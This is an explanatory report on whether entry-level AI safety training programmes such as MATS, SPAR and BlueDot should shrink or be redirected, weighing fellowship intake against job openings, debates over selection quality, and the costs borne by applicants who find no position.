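# Should entry-level AI safety training be scaled back or redirected?

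## How people train for AI safety work, and what the dispute is about

AI safety work aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study what goes on inside neural networks (interpretability), and look for ways to make models behave as their developers intend (alignment). Governance work concerns laws, standards and company policies. Other people run the organisations that do this work, or recruit and train newcomers, which insiders call field-building. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, published by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on AI safety in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025. 80,000 Hours also runs a job board that lists AI safety vacancies.

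Some of these people work at AI companies, mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others work for governments (the UK's AI Security Institute is a large employer by the field's standards), in university research groups, or at non-profits such as METR, which measures what AI models can do. Most of the employers are small. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 technical organisations, with an estimated average of about nine full-time staff each. An organisation of that size cannot easily take on five beginners at once, however good they are.

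### The route in

A newcomer usually begins with an introductory course. Many take one from BlueDot Impact, a team of seven whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. Those who want to do technical research may go on to a bootcamp such as ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which trains them intensively in machine-learning engineering for several weeks. The next step is a fellowship, a selective and often paid programme in which the newcomer carries out a project under a mentor, usually over some months. A fellowship may then lead to a job. In this report, "entry-level training" means the courses, bootcamps and fellowships for people who have not yet held a full-time AI safety job, and "intake" means the number of people these programmes admit in a year.

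Fellowships differ in time commitment, location and funding. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, so students can do it alongside a degree. It offered more than 130 three-month projects in spring 2026. MATS (the letters now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security) is full-time and mostly in person, in Berkeley and London. For its first autumn cohort, MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month for ten weeks, plus housing, meals and $8,000 a month for computing, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. The autumn cohort was part of a move to three cohorts a year.

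Some employers run fellowships. OpenAI's pilot runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Anthropic funds and mentors fellows, and one of their projects is an example of what a strong fellow can produce. The fellows took a model with a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, picked up the preference, provided that both had started from the same base model.

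*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, last updated in September 2026, sorts programmes into a grid by four stages of readiness and three tracks: technical research, policy, and generalist work (running programmes, operations or organisations rather than mainly doing research). The placings are rough, and one reader called it "wild" to see part-time SPAR in the same box as ERA, a more competitive fellowship. Many people also skip stages. Christopher Clay went through 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine of the more advanced fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that only 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand.

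Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work and probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring. One of its largest commitments to field-building, which it calls "capacity-building", was $50 million over two years to Kairos (2026), the organisation that runs SPAR.

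### Counting trainees and jobs

The best figures on intake cover fellowships only. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of research fellows finishing in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. It also gives a rougher estimate, in the mid-hundreds, for the number of people who finish governance fellowships each year. 80,000 Hours reports a similar estimate by Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, of around 2,000 research fellows and only around 300 fellows of any other kind. The two estimates agree well on research fellows but less well on the rest, perhaps because a governance fellow who writes policy papers could be counted in either group.

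Many of the research fellowships admit fewer than 3% of applicants. SPAR is less selective. Kairos received 6,000 applications for a recent SPAR round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or at least one in twelve. Rates like these make the number of applicants seem larger than it is, because one person can apply to six programmes and be rejected by all of them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so a shortage of places does not explain every rejection. Selectors may not have thought the next applicant was good enough.

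The size of the workforce is harder to measure. McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety in 2025, 600 in technical roles and 500 in non-technical ones. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. The total therefore covers people at organisations with a recognisable focus on AI safety and misses academics or company researchers who do similar work under another name. He estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had 10 technical staff, but a researcher there told him it had about 18. His count is also too high in places. He included 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

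Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, estimates that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff. He gave the range in passing in an online discussion, without a breakdown, so nobody can tell how much of the difference from McAleese's figure comes from growth and how much from a wider definition. No one seems to have done a careful count for 2026, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists one among the things somebody should publish.

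BlueDot's results offer a crude check on McAleese's count of 1,100 staff. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time AI safety roles. If the whole field had only 1,100 staff, almost all of them would be BlueDot alumni, including people who were senior before BlueDot existed, which cannot be right. Either the field is much bigger than McAleese's count or the BlueDot figure uses a broad definition of an AI safety role, and quite possibly both.

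The usual estimate is that the field grows by 25% a year. Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders* gives this figure and contrasts it with applications to MATS fellowships, which were growing by 80% a year. At 25% growth, Kidd's headcount of 2,000 to 4,000 would mean 500 to 1,000 new posts a year. With 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows, there would be between two and five fellows for each new post. McAleese's count of 1,100 would mean 275 new posts, with seven or more fellows for each.

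This is not a forecast of how many fellows will go without work. Some people are counted more than once. In Clay's data, 21.5% of fellows had done at least one other fellowship, and he suspects that people leave the more junior ones off their profiles, though only those who did two within the year inflate the 2026 total. Some fellows are students who will return to their degrees and may not look for a job for years. Others already have relevant experience. MATS has taken people who had done AI safety research before, and OpenAI's pilot is open to working researchers and engineers.

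The count of posts also omits openings created when people leave. If one in ten of 4,000 staff left in a year, employers would have to hire 400 people just to keep the field the same size. The 25% growth rate is uncertain, too. Kidd gives no derivation for it, calls the essay a collection of "hot takes", and is discussing research staff, so the figure doesn't cover policy or operations. McAleese's fitted curve for technical staff gives a similar rate of 21% a year. But his totals of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 imply growth of about 40% a year, although some of that reflects a more complete list rather than real growth. At 40%, Kidd's field would add 800 to 1,600 posts in a year.

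Many vacancies require experience, partly because the field is short of people who can supervise juniors, and fellows compete for the rest with applicants who never did a fellowship. So fellowships probably produce people faster than employers add posts that a beginner could fill. No one knows how large the gap is. If you take the largest headcount, the fastest growth, the turnover in the example and the lowest number of fellows, there are as many openings as fellows, at 2,000 each.

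Past results look better than the sum suggests. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that about 80% of the alumni it covered were still working in AI safety, close to the share MATS reports for its own alumni. Clay calls this number directional. He judged by eye what counted as AI safety, and people who left the field may be less likely to advertise an old fellowship. The alumni also come from earlier cohorts, so their record doesn't establish how the 2026 cohort will do. Kairos used a stricter test. It searched its records for people in full-time jobs at what it considers core AI safety organisations, checked each by hand, and found about 80 people. That is a small number for an organisation that now takes more than 500 people in one round of one programme, though Kairos calls it conservative and many of its recent trainees have had little time to find work.

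### What people disagree about

Vacancies in AI safety are slow to fill, so the problem is not simply a surplus of trainees. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side, describes an organisation that received 670 applications for a single post. Some interviewees complained that positions stay open for months while the field keeps asking for more people. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates a round who seemed qualified to advance. At one organisation, though, candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

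Because the field is small, a rejection matters more than it would elsewhere. Someone whom Harvard or Google turns down can go to another good university or company, but Kidd doubts that AI safety has a comparable second tier. He thinks the best option for many rejected applicants is to do a doctorate in computer science or build their skills in an ordinary technology job. He concedes that this answer is deeply unsatisfying for people who, like him, expect very powerful AI soon.

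The debate combines three decisions that are better considered separately. The most direct is whether programmes should admit fewer people. Hardly anyone proposes that outright, but there is an older, related concern about quality. A 2022 memo, which Kidd calls influential, argued that a mass movement would dilute the field. Kidd disagrees, and in *AI safety undervalues founders* he treats cutting grants to slow growth as a last resort.

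Which jobs newcomers should train for is a separate decision. The system has produced 2,000 research fellows and 300 fellows of all other kinds combined, while employers struggle to find people to run operations and programmes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that more research training would still do good if it reached more senior people or filled the remaining gaps in hiring. Somebody who accepts that could want a larger intake and still think most current programmes prepare people for the wrong jobs.

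The dispute is also about money, because a grant that pays for training places could instead pay experienced researchers to supervise, or pay the salaries of people who have finished their training and found no opening. Moving the money need not reduce intake by much if the funder is increasing its total spending, and it might let programmes grow later. But a funder who moves it has to judge that the next dollar does more good after the fellowship than during it.

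All of this depends on what a training place adds to the field, which counting alumni in jobs does not measure. An added entrant is someone who works in AI safety and would not have done so without the programme. Displacement happens when a trainee gets a job that another suitable person would otherwise have filled. For example, Maya, a programmer at a bank, does a fellowship and then joins a team that tests AI models. She is an added entrant because she would still be at the bank without the fellowship. But the team's runner-up, Tom, who was nearly as good, gives up and returns to web development. The field has as many people as it would have had without Maya's training, and it gains only the difference between her work and Tom's. If Tom had found another AI safety job, or if the team would have left the post empty rather than hire him, the field would have gained the whole of Maya's work.

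80,000 Hours illustrates the possible effect of training with a hypothetical calculation. If BlueDot's courses made each of its nearly 1,000 alumni in AI safety jobs 10% more likely to enter the field, they would have added about 100 careers, a large effect for a team of seven. The 10% is an assumption, and the calculation doesn't account for displacement. If equally good candidates would otherwise have filled half of those 100 jobs, the field gained about 50 people.

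How often cases like Tom's arise depends on the job. 80,000 Hours finds that the best candidate is often much better than the second best, and that employers sometimes cannot fill a post at all. Displacement does little harm in those cases. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that an ordinary hire should be compared with a reasonably good replacement, whereas a founder may create an organisation, and jobs in it, that would not otherwise exist. Displacement is likely to matter most where many similar people compete for a fixed number of junior research posts, the kind of job most fellowships prepare people for.

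## The dispute over expanding the MATS fellowship

After the 2022 memo on dilution, critics made more specific complaints about training programmes. They said the programmes were producing more would-be alignment researchers than the field had jobs for, and that some trainees would drift into capabilities research, which makes AI models more powerful. They also said that a rush of newcomers who were naive, or too ready to defer to their seniors, would make the whole field reason worse. Responding for MATS in May 2023, Kidd accepted that these concerns were real and important.

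He replied that the number of jobs isn't fixed. Three alumni had already started teams or organisations that hired people, and he expected more funders and employers to arrive as interest in AI rose. He also counted alumni who returned to a university or an ordinary technology job as successes if they did more alignment-relevant work there or gained skills for a later move. This standard is generous, since most people who leave could claim to meet it.

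On capabilities, Kidd argued that most scholars (MATS's word for its fellows at the time) would have worked in AI anyway. The median scholar was doing a master's or a doctorate in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. MATS also paid less than an industry internship and expected applicants to know the basics of AI safety, partly to deter people who only wanted a way into AI. He estimated that one additional median scholar working on safety was worth five to ten additional median capabilities researchers, because most of the latter do things like image generation and because safety has more easy gains left. By that estimate, even if five scholars per cohort went into capabilities, which he thought very unlikely, they would cancel the work of at most one scholar who stayed in safety.

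The word "median" is the problem, because someone who trains under a scientist at a leading AI company and then joins the team that builds its models is probably not a median capabilities researcher. A person who helped with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) between 2018 and 2020 later said that the workshops' most obvious effect on any participant was that one left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS alumni do capabilities work at the leading companies.

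One reader of the 2023 post thought the precautions were pointless because everybody already knew that AI offered money and status. MATS agreed about the hype but kept the filter, because an applicant with no interest in catastrophic risk might do harm by taking the place of one who cared about it. MATS expected to be less selective once the field had grown.

To protect the quality of the field's reasoning, MATS required scholars to write a plan one month into the in-person phase, explaining how AI might cause harm and how their project would help. It also mixed scholars from different research groups in housing and discussions. A reader pointed out that too many naive views and too much deference are different problems, and that fixing one can worsen the other. Beginners who learn mainly from other beginners pick up bad habits, so the field needs more experienced people willing to teach.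 MATS replied that it generally didn't accept scholars without a mentor.

By that measure MATS has expanded carefully. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report 63 fellows and 20 mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort. For summer 2026, its largest cohort up to then, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, roughly twice as many fellows and five times as many mentors. So if quality has dropped, a shortage of mentors is unlikely to be the reason, though a change in the kind of mentor may be.

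### Whether selection can keep standards up

Kidd returned to the dilution concern in November 2025, in *AI safety undervalues founders*, which mainly argues for giving founders more status and support. He said he didn't really understand the concern. If outreach brings in many weak candidates, he argued, they can still be turned down for research grants and later programmes such as ARENA and MATS, and forums can moderate what they post. As a last resort, funders can withhold grants. He added that most smart people don't work on AI safety, so newcomers needn't be worse than the people already there, and that total impact could rise even if the average fell. For example, if the number of researchers doubles and average output falls by a fifth, the field produces 60% more.

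That sum only works if newcomers leave everyone else's output alone. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, where the essay appeared, thinks they do not. Kidd was wrong to think that later stages could filter, he replied, because the people you try to filter out will turn against you. They believe that the field owes them resources. Their efforts to get in make almost every way of judging talent less reliable, and in the worst case organised groups try to damage the field's judgement so that it will admit them. Habryka sees the same thing at elite universities, which face pressure to lower their admission standards and inflate grades from people whom they would not have admitted in earlier decades. (His own advice is to tell people early if they are unlikely to succeed.)

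He pointed to a mechanism called the market for lemons, from a model that the economist George Akerlof published in 1970. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are lemons worth $4,000. Sellers know which is which, but buyers can't tell, so they offer the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars want at least $8,000, so they keep them. Buyers notice that only lemons are left and cut their offer to $4,000. Good cars disappear from the market, even though buyers would pay up to $10,000 for a car they knew was good.

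In a fellowship, the applicants are the sellers. They know how much they care about AI risk and how well they understand it, but the selector sees only signs of these things, such as a blog post, a reference, or a project on a fashionable topic. Once people learn which signs selectors reward, uncommitted applicants can produce them too. The selector then has to trust every sign less, and serious candidates must put in more effort to stand out or do something else. The best candidates have the most other options, so they may be the first to leave, which makes the result worse than ordinary bluffing.

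How well the comparison to a market for lemons applies depends on how well selectors can judge applicants. A buyer who could drive a car for ten weeks before paying would not be fooled by many lemons, and MATS observes its fellows for about that long before deciding who gets an extension. A commenter who also works in field-building noted that investment banks and quantitative trading firms get many applicants who study the selection process, and still seem to do fine. But a trading firm finds out fairly soon whether a new hire makes money, while it may take years to find out whether a piece of AI safety research helped. The same commenter thought the field might need to grow massively anyway and accept some loss of trust.

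In another reply in the thread, a commenter argued that even honest applicants create problems, and compared fast growth to Eternal September, a phrase from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. New students joined Usenet each September and gradually learned its norms, but in 1993 commercial providers opened it to the public and newcomers kept arriving all year. If AI safety grows slowly, recruits can absorb what the field knows and pass it on, but if it grows too fast, they mostly meet other newcomers. The commenter added that filtering takes money and skilled people's time, and that good applicants are easier to miss in a larger pile. Weak local groups would also hold back promising beginners long before any later programme saw them, which strict admission at MATS can't fix.

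MATS has since started using language models to filter applicants, which saves a great deal of expert time. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application records that is not on MATS's website, describes the summer 2026 round. A language model removed applicants who plainly fell short, and language models then scored the rest against written criteria. Of 2,203 applicants, 804 reached review by mentors' teams and 126 received offers. This process may also suit the imitators Habryka described, since applicants can learn to write for fixed criteria applied by a machine, with help from a language model of their own.

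### Whether the participants have become worse

Kidd told Habryka that he might be naive about how easily a programme can adjust its standards, but that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort for four years and he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower it. Habryka was astonished. He thought it very obvious that the median participant had become worse over the last few cohorts, and had assumed that MATS knew this and accepted it in exchange for larger cohorts. He said that by the end of a recent cohort, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. He thought participants might be better machine-learning researchers than their predecessors but contributed less to the field. He took Kidd's confidence as a sign of the danger, because MATS is the main target of people who learn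 to look good.

This argument is hard to answer from inside the programme, because if MATS notices nobody gaming its selection, they may be hiding it well. Kidd replied that MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who finished every stage). It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. He said that mentor ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, an online coding test, had all consistently increased, though he had no charts ready. From his own experience, he thought the claim about half the participants was incorrect.

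The acceptance rate is the least useful of these figures because it doesn't measure how many applicants are strong. Suppose a programme has 30 places and 90 applicants, 30 of them strong. It admits 33%, and a perfect selector picks only strong applicants. Three years later it has 86 places and 2,000 applicants, 40 of them strong. The rate has fallen to 4.3%, yet even a perfect selector must fill 46 places, more than half, with weaker applicants. If 200 of the 2,000 were strong, the rate would be the same, but every fellow could be strong.

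Habryka also said that his argument assumes a falling acceptance rate, since more competition gives people more reason to study the selectors. The rate has also stopped moving in Kidd's favour. It was 5.7% in summer 2026, when MATS made 126 offers, up from 4.3% a year earlier, though this doesn't show that standards dropped. Kidd's better evidence is an undated comment, written when MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety research. If that is still true, MATS could add places for some time before it ran out of strong applicants.

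Habryka found the mentor ratings more interesting, and asked whether Kidd had them broken down by individual mentor. The overall average can rise just because the mentors have changed. For example, a theorist might have given her fellows an average of 7 out of 10 in 2022 but give 6.5 now, because the newer ones understand less. If MATS has since added an engineer who wants people who can run experiments quickly, and he gives the same number of fellows an average of 9, the programme's average would have risen from 7 to 7.75, even though the only mentor who rated both groups scored the newer one lower. Following the same mentors from cohort to cohort would remove this effect. That comparison would be fairer but still imperfect, because mentors' standards shift and a mentor who takes one or two fellows at a time provides very little data.

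Nobody seems to have published such a breakdown. The unsigned analysis does give average ratings for four cohorts, the last of which came after the exchange.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean rating out of 10 | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The table shows neither the consistent increase in ratings that Kidd claimed nor the continuous decline that Habryka described. Across the three most recent cohorts when Kidd wrote, ratings had risen and then fallen, though he may have been relying on earlier cohorts that the table omits. The analysis treats the ratings as stable, which seems a little cautious about the winter 2026 cohort, but its measures changed between cohorts, so small differences mean little. The analysis also describes maintaining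 quality in a growing programme as an achievement of a sort.

The rating is an average of four marks, for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The last two cover what Habryka thinks has declined. If half of a recent cohort couldn't explain why AI is dangerous, you would expect the average to fall. However, the marks tend to move together, and a single underlying score accounts for 60–70% of the variation in them. Mentors may be basing all four marks on one general impression (a halo effect), in which case a fellow who codes well also gets a good mark for safety knowledge.

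CodeSignal scores support Kidd's position even less. In three cohorts they predicted fairly well who would get in, but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This fits Habryka's suspicion that selectors were rewarding a signal with little substance. The weak correlation could also arise because only people who got in receive ratings. If nearly all of them did well on the test, the small differences between their scores can't predict much. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. All the application data combined explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort, which weakens the argument that later selection stages can protect quality.

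One person in the discussion, who had been a fellow in both the fourth cohort and the eighth (summer 2025), guessed that quality had gone down slightly. They said the earlier cohort had more people who impressed them a lot, but also more who were very incompetent. Some fellows in the later cohort had apparently never thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned, and in a poll a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's book on the subject. One person's memory of two cohorts is weak evidence. But if a few exceptional people do most of the research that matters, as the commenter who raised Eternal September suspects, losing some of them could do harm even if average quality stayed the same.

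Another explanation in the thread, which doesn't involve cheating, is that the first cohorts drew on a backlog of people who had been interested in AI safety for years but had never had a programme to apply to. After they had taken part, each new cohort was bound to include more newcomers to the subject. If this is right, returning to smaller cohorts would not bring back the earlier kind of participant. MATS would have to teach newcomers what the early participants had learned over years, but Kidd says that its strategy workshops and reading groups have generally drawn low engagement.

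### Whether growth led to easier problems

Kidd thinks Habryka was seeing a change in the kind of research MATS does. More of its mentors now run experiments and fewer do theory, so the average fellow spends far more time on machine learning and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier. Kidd welcomes this change, and he also approved of what Habryka had guessed, that many mentors now care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research. MATS had pushed in this direction for a while. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, it planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability. It also planned to set up an advisory board for choosing mentors and to reduce the dominance of interpretability. In summer 2026, 107 of the 126 people with offers had applied to the experimental track and 36 to the theory track, with some applying to both.

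Habryka and Kidd agree on much of what happened but disagree about whether a fellow needs to grasp the larger problem. Habryka worries about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about existential risk, and expects that large employers will always push training programmes to produce competent staff rather than people who can judge what is worth doing. Kidd answers that most of the technical mentors Habryka rates highly believe researchers can learn this judgement on the job.

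A commenter whom Kidd calls Jeremy had a harsher objection. He wrote that it is very difficult to get other people to work on the right problem, because they slip off onto an easier one that turns out to be useless. In his view, MATS had "kicked out" almost all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment and brought in many who worked on easy ones. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, both of whom he thought did important research. He said MATS had made a tough decision on the advice of a committee that included experts in their field, and that one of the two had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. Jeremy later added that his comment had been low-effort criticism without argument, and that MATS was the most impressively well-run organisation he had come across. But he still thinks that most of the field has its priorities wrong, and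 that MATS can't excuse itself by deferring to a committee drawn from that field.

Ratings and placements can't settle whether fellows are working on the wrong problems, since the committee, the mentors and the employers may all be wrong about this in the same way. The objection has little to do with how many people MATS admits, because a programme of only 20 fellows could also put all of them on the wrong problems. A programme of 200 could reserve places for unpopular ideas, and Kidd says MATS tries to do something like this by choosing some mentors for variety.

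Another MATS mentor made a narrower complaint. He thought most of the projects at the latest poster session were shallow, and he blamed the incentives. A finished project that employers can understand helps a fellow's career most, even if the mentor would prefer three months of careful thought. For his latest cohort, he had therefore picked people who would be happy to think without producing much visible work. This is risky for a fellow who needs a job after the programme, and the risk grows as more fellows compete for jobs.

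## The complaint against 80,000 Hours and the costs to people who find no job

Unlike MATS fellows, many people who try to enter AI safety get neither a mentor nor a stipend, and some of them blame the organisations that encouraged them. Nick (2026) made this complaint in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, posted on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and 80,000 Hours and much of the AI safety field have roots in it.

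Nick noticed that every vacancy on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. He thought this was good for the work but hard to reconcile with the claim that the problems are neglected. Some of the employers have plenty of money, and he asked why they don't create more jobs if the next five to ten years matter as much as they believe. He also thought that if only a few people get paid jobs while everyone else is supposed to donate or volunteer, somebody should say so plainly.

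Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, gave two explanations. Applicants with great credentials often don't fit the post, which may require an unusual set of skills and a lot of background knowledge. He also said that a field can need more people while its organisations have too few managers to take them on. Employers described the same shortage to Rocket and colleagues. Barnes agreed that posts at EA organisations were very competitive, but added that many useful jobs lie elsewhere.

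Nick replied that an employer with 300 good applicants picks the one who needs the least supervision, and can be that selective only because it has plenty of people. During the pandemic, technology companies that urgently wanted staff hired people who didn't quite fit and trained them. (Many of those companies then laid off thousands in 2022 and 2023, so this may not be a model to copy.) He argued that if AI safety lacks managers, funders should pay for managers and training.

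Another user, Laing, thought the public message was wrong even if Barnes was right about the cause. Ebenezer Dukakis compared the message to that of a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over the city but runs out after 50 customers. The tacos are delicious, but that won't comfort someone who drove across town for one, and they may never come back. Dukakis thought the restaurant should keep advertising but say that it only had tacos for the first 50 customers. Another user, Larks, answered that people might take the queue as a sign of quality and arrive earlier the next day.

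The comparison captures the disappointment well but leaves out the employer's incentives. Unlike a restaurant, which gains nothing from the customers it turns away, an employer gets a wider choice from extra applicants, so it has less reason to correct the advertisement. The message hasn't changed much. In May 2026, BlueDot held a panel called "AI Safety Needs Generalists", and *On revolutionary love in AI safety* describes frustration in the chat among attendees whom a programme for generalists had just rejected.

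### What the search costs, and who pays

Applications take up a lot of time. Ball (2025), in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, reported about 25 applications to EA organisations of all kinds in roughly half a year. Each vacancy attracted hundreds of applicants, and one attracted more than 1,200. Employers often suggest spending an hour on the first form, but Dinesh, in *Rethinking application feedback*, estimates that it takes two to three. Later stages take longer. One person in *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team.

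Many people also work unpaid to make themselves employable. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes treating paid work as a side project for six months. Marais redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and another's whole website as a volunteer, took a course, and went to a conference. By June, Marais had promising leads but no contract.

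At least three of the 18 professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and seven could no longer justify continuing. The LessWrong user t14n became convinced around 2018 that AI safety was important, spent several years studying and working to find a role, and then gave up.

How useful the training is to someone who finds no AI safety job depends on what they learned. A person who spends a year on machine-learning engineering can use those skills at ordinary technology companies. Someone who spends the year on proposals for licensing AI developers has fewer employers to choose from, and knowledge of how the AI safety field works is of very little use outside it.

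People without savings suffer most from a long search, especially if they have children or debts. Ball quotes a friend, who has a mortgage and a child, as calling EA careers "pie-in-the-sky". Karen Maria Alston, commenting on Marais's post, asked whether the field was selecting people who could afford months of uncertainty instead of those who could contribute most. Her mentor was leaving because of family obligations and the need for an income.

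These accounts come from people with a reason to complain, so they can't show how common such losses are. The programmes could find out by following up with rejected applicants, but they don't seem to have tried. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes and found none that had published such a follow-up.

The decision about intake depends on the cost of one more training place. Suppose that one trainee in four goes on to spend six unpaid months looking for AI safety work, and could have earned $5,000 a month elsewhere. This adds $7,500 to the average cost of a place. MATS's stipend and computing budget for ten weeks come to about $30,000 before housing, meals and staff, so the extra cost wouldn't turn a good fellowship into a bad one. For a short online course, the same loss could exceed what the organiser spends per student. Cutting a place would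 not save the full $7,500, though, since some people would keep applying elsewhere without the training.

### What employers gain from more applicants

Anaeli V., a commenter on Nick's thread, claimed that if only a tenth as many people applied for these jobs, the best applicants would be hardly any worse. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes a position with 670 applicants that can serve as a test of this claim.

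Suppose that ability follows a bell curve, so that about one applicant in six is more than one standard deviation above average and one in 44 is more than two. An employer who could judge ability perfectly would hire someone who was, on average, about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean from a pool of 670 applicants, and about 2.4 above it from 67 drawn at random from the same people. The larger pool therefore improves the hire by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation.

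Real employers can't judge applicants perfectly. If selection scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance, only half of an advantage in scores carries over to the job, so the gain falls to about 0.4 standard deviations. The employer can then expect someone better than 94% of the applicants instead of 88%. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible but uncertain. At MATS, application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6 and gains of 0.2 to 0.4. Those correlations cover only people whom MATS admitted, and selectors may be better at telling applicants apart in a full pool.

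This gain requires 603 extra applicants. At two hours each, they spend about 1,200 hours applying, or 30 weeks of full-time work. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $24,000. If the new employee stays for two years, the larger pool is worth having when an improvement of one standard deviation in performance is worth more than about $30,000 a year. At $50 an hour, which is closer to what an experienced professional earns, the threshold is $75,000 a year.

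Many employers would say the difference is worth more than that. In a survey cited in Ball's thread, people who run EA organisations put the gap in value between their first and second choices at a median of $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. Ball objected that only seven people responded. Another commenter doubted that employers can tell who their best candidate is, because even a section of the SAT, a long and carefully designed American admissions test, has too much measurement error to reliably identify the best student. An employer who ran the same process five times might choose three or four different people.

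The calculation also assumes that the extra applicants are as good as the rest. The gain is smaller if they are people who would not normally have bothered to apply, and larger if a few people are far better than a bell curve would predict.

Fake applications change the result more than either of these. *New talent is coming to AI safety* considers a case in which 90% of applications are AI-generated junk. The pool of 670 would then contain 67 serious candidates, and a random tenth of the pool would contain only about seven. The best of 67 is one standard deviation better than the best of seven, or half a standard deviation better if selection is imperfect, and the 60 extra serious applicants spend only 120 hours in total. Anaeli V.'s claim is therefore weakest when most applications are junk.

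Each additional applicant benefits the employer less than the last. If training programmes doubled the pool from 670 to 1,340 equally good people, the employer could expect a hire only about 0.1 of a standard deviation better. A programme that made each of the original 670 people better by that amount would help the employer just as much, without anyone else having to apply. For jobs that already attract hundreds of serious candidates, this favours better training over more places.

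### Whether the costs are justified

Defenders of broad recruitment say that people who find no job still leave with useful skills. This is a good reply for engineers but a weaker one for people in governance. But a machine-learning engineer whom safety organisations reject can use those skills in capabilities research instead. t14n thought the bar for safety work seemed higher than for capabilities work.

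AnonSoothsayer, an applicant writing on the EA Forum, objects to advertisements that urge people to apply if they are in doubt, when in practice the employer expects 1,000 hours of earlier work in AI safety. If employers do choose this way, the applicant hasn't agreed to the real risk. Adults are entitled to take risks with their own careers, and many try to become actors or novelists at worse odds, but aspiring actors know that most of them will fail.

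Employers have a reason for the wording. Bella, who has run hiring rounds at 80,000 Hours, said that some people underrate themselves, and that women and ethnic minorities are more likely to rule themselves out. Ula Zarosa, who has worked at several EA charities, doubted that anyone could be franker without losing some of the people the charities need. This is a real drawback of frankness, but it doesn't justify keeping the odds from everyone.

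When a commenter suggested that MATS fill one cohort at random from its best applicants, to measure the programme's effect, Kidd answered that the field is racing against time and that admitting even slightly worse fellows could matter greatly. If he is right, a gain of 0.4 might be worth far more than 1,200 hours. But short timelines also make those hours more valuable, because the applicants could have spent them working on AI safety. Urgency is also no reason to leave a post empty for months while looking for someone slightly better.

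### Remedies that leave intake alone

Several people in these discussions want employers and fellowships to publish how many people applied and how many they selected. *Stop applying and get to work* (2025), whose author had spent about seven months mainly on applications, also calls on them to admit when somebody without experience has less than a 1% chance of being selected.

Publishing numbers may not shorten the queue. *The More You Know*, an experiment with 2.3 million LinkedIn users, found that people who saw the number of applicants for a job were 3.5% more likely to finish an application. Fradkin, Bhole and Horton (2026), in *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search*, found that this information also increased applications overall, but moved people towards vacancies with few applicants. So Larks was partly right about queues, but moving people would still help if the crowding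 is uneven, as it seems to be. Bella's last five rounds attracted 91 to 137 applicants each, compared with 1,200 at Ball's most crowded employer. In the LinkedIn experiment, the effect was larger for women than for men, which should ease the worry that honest figures would put women off. But a count of applicants is less discouraging than a statement that beginners have almost no chance.

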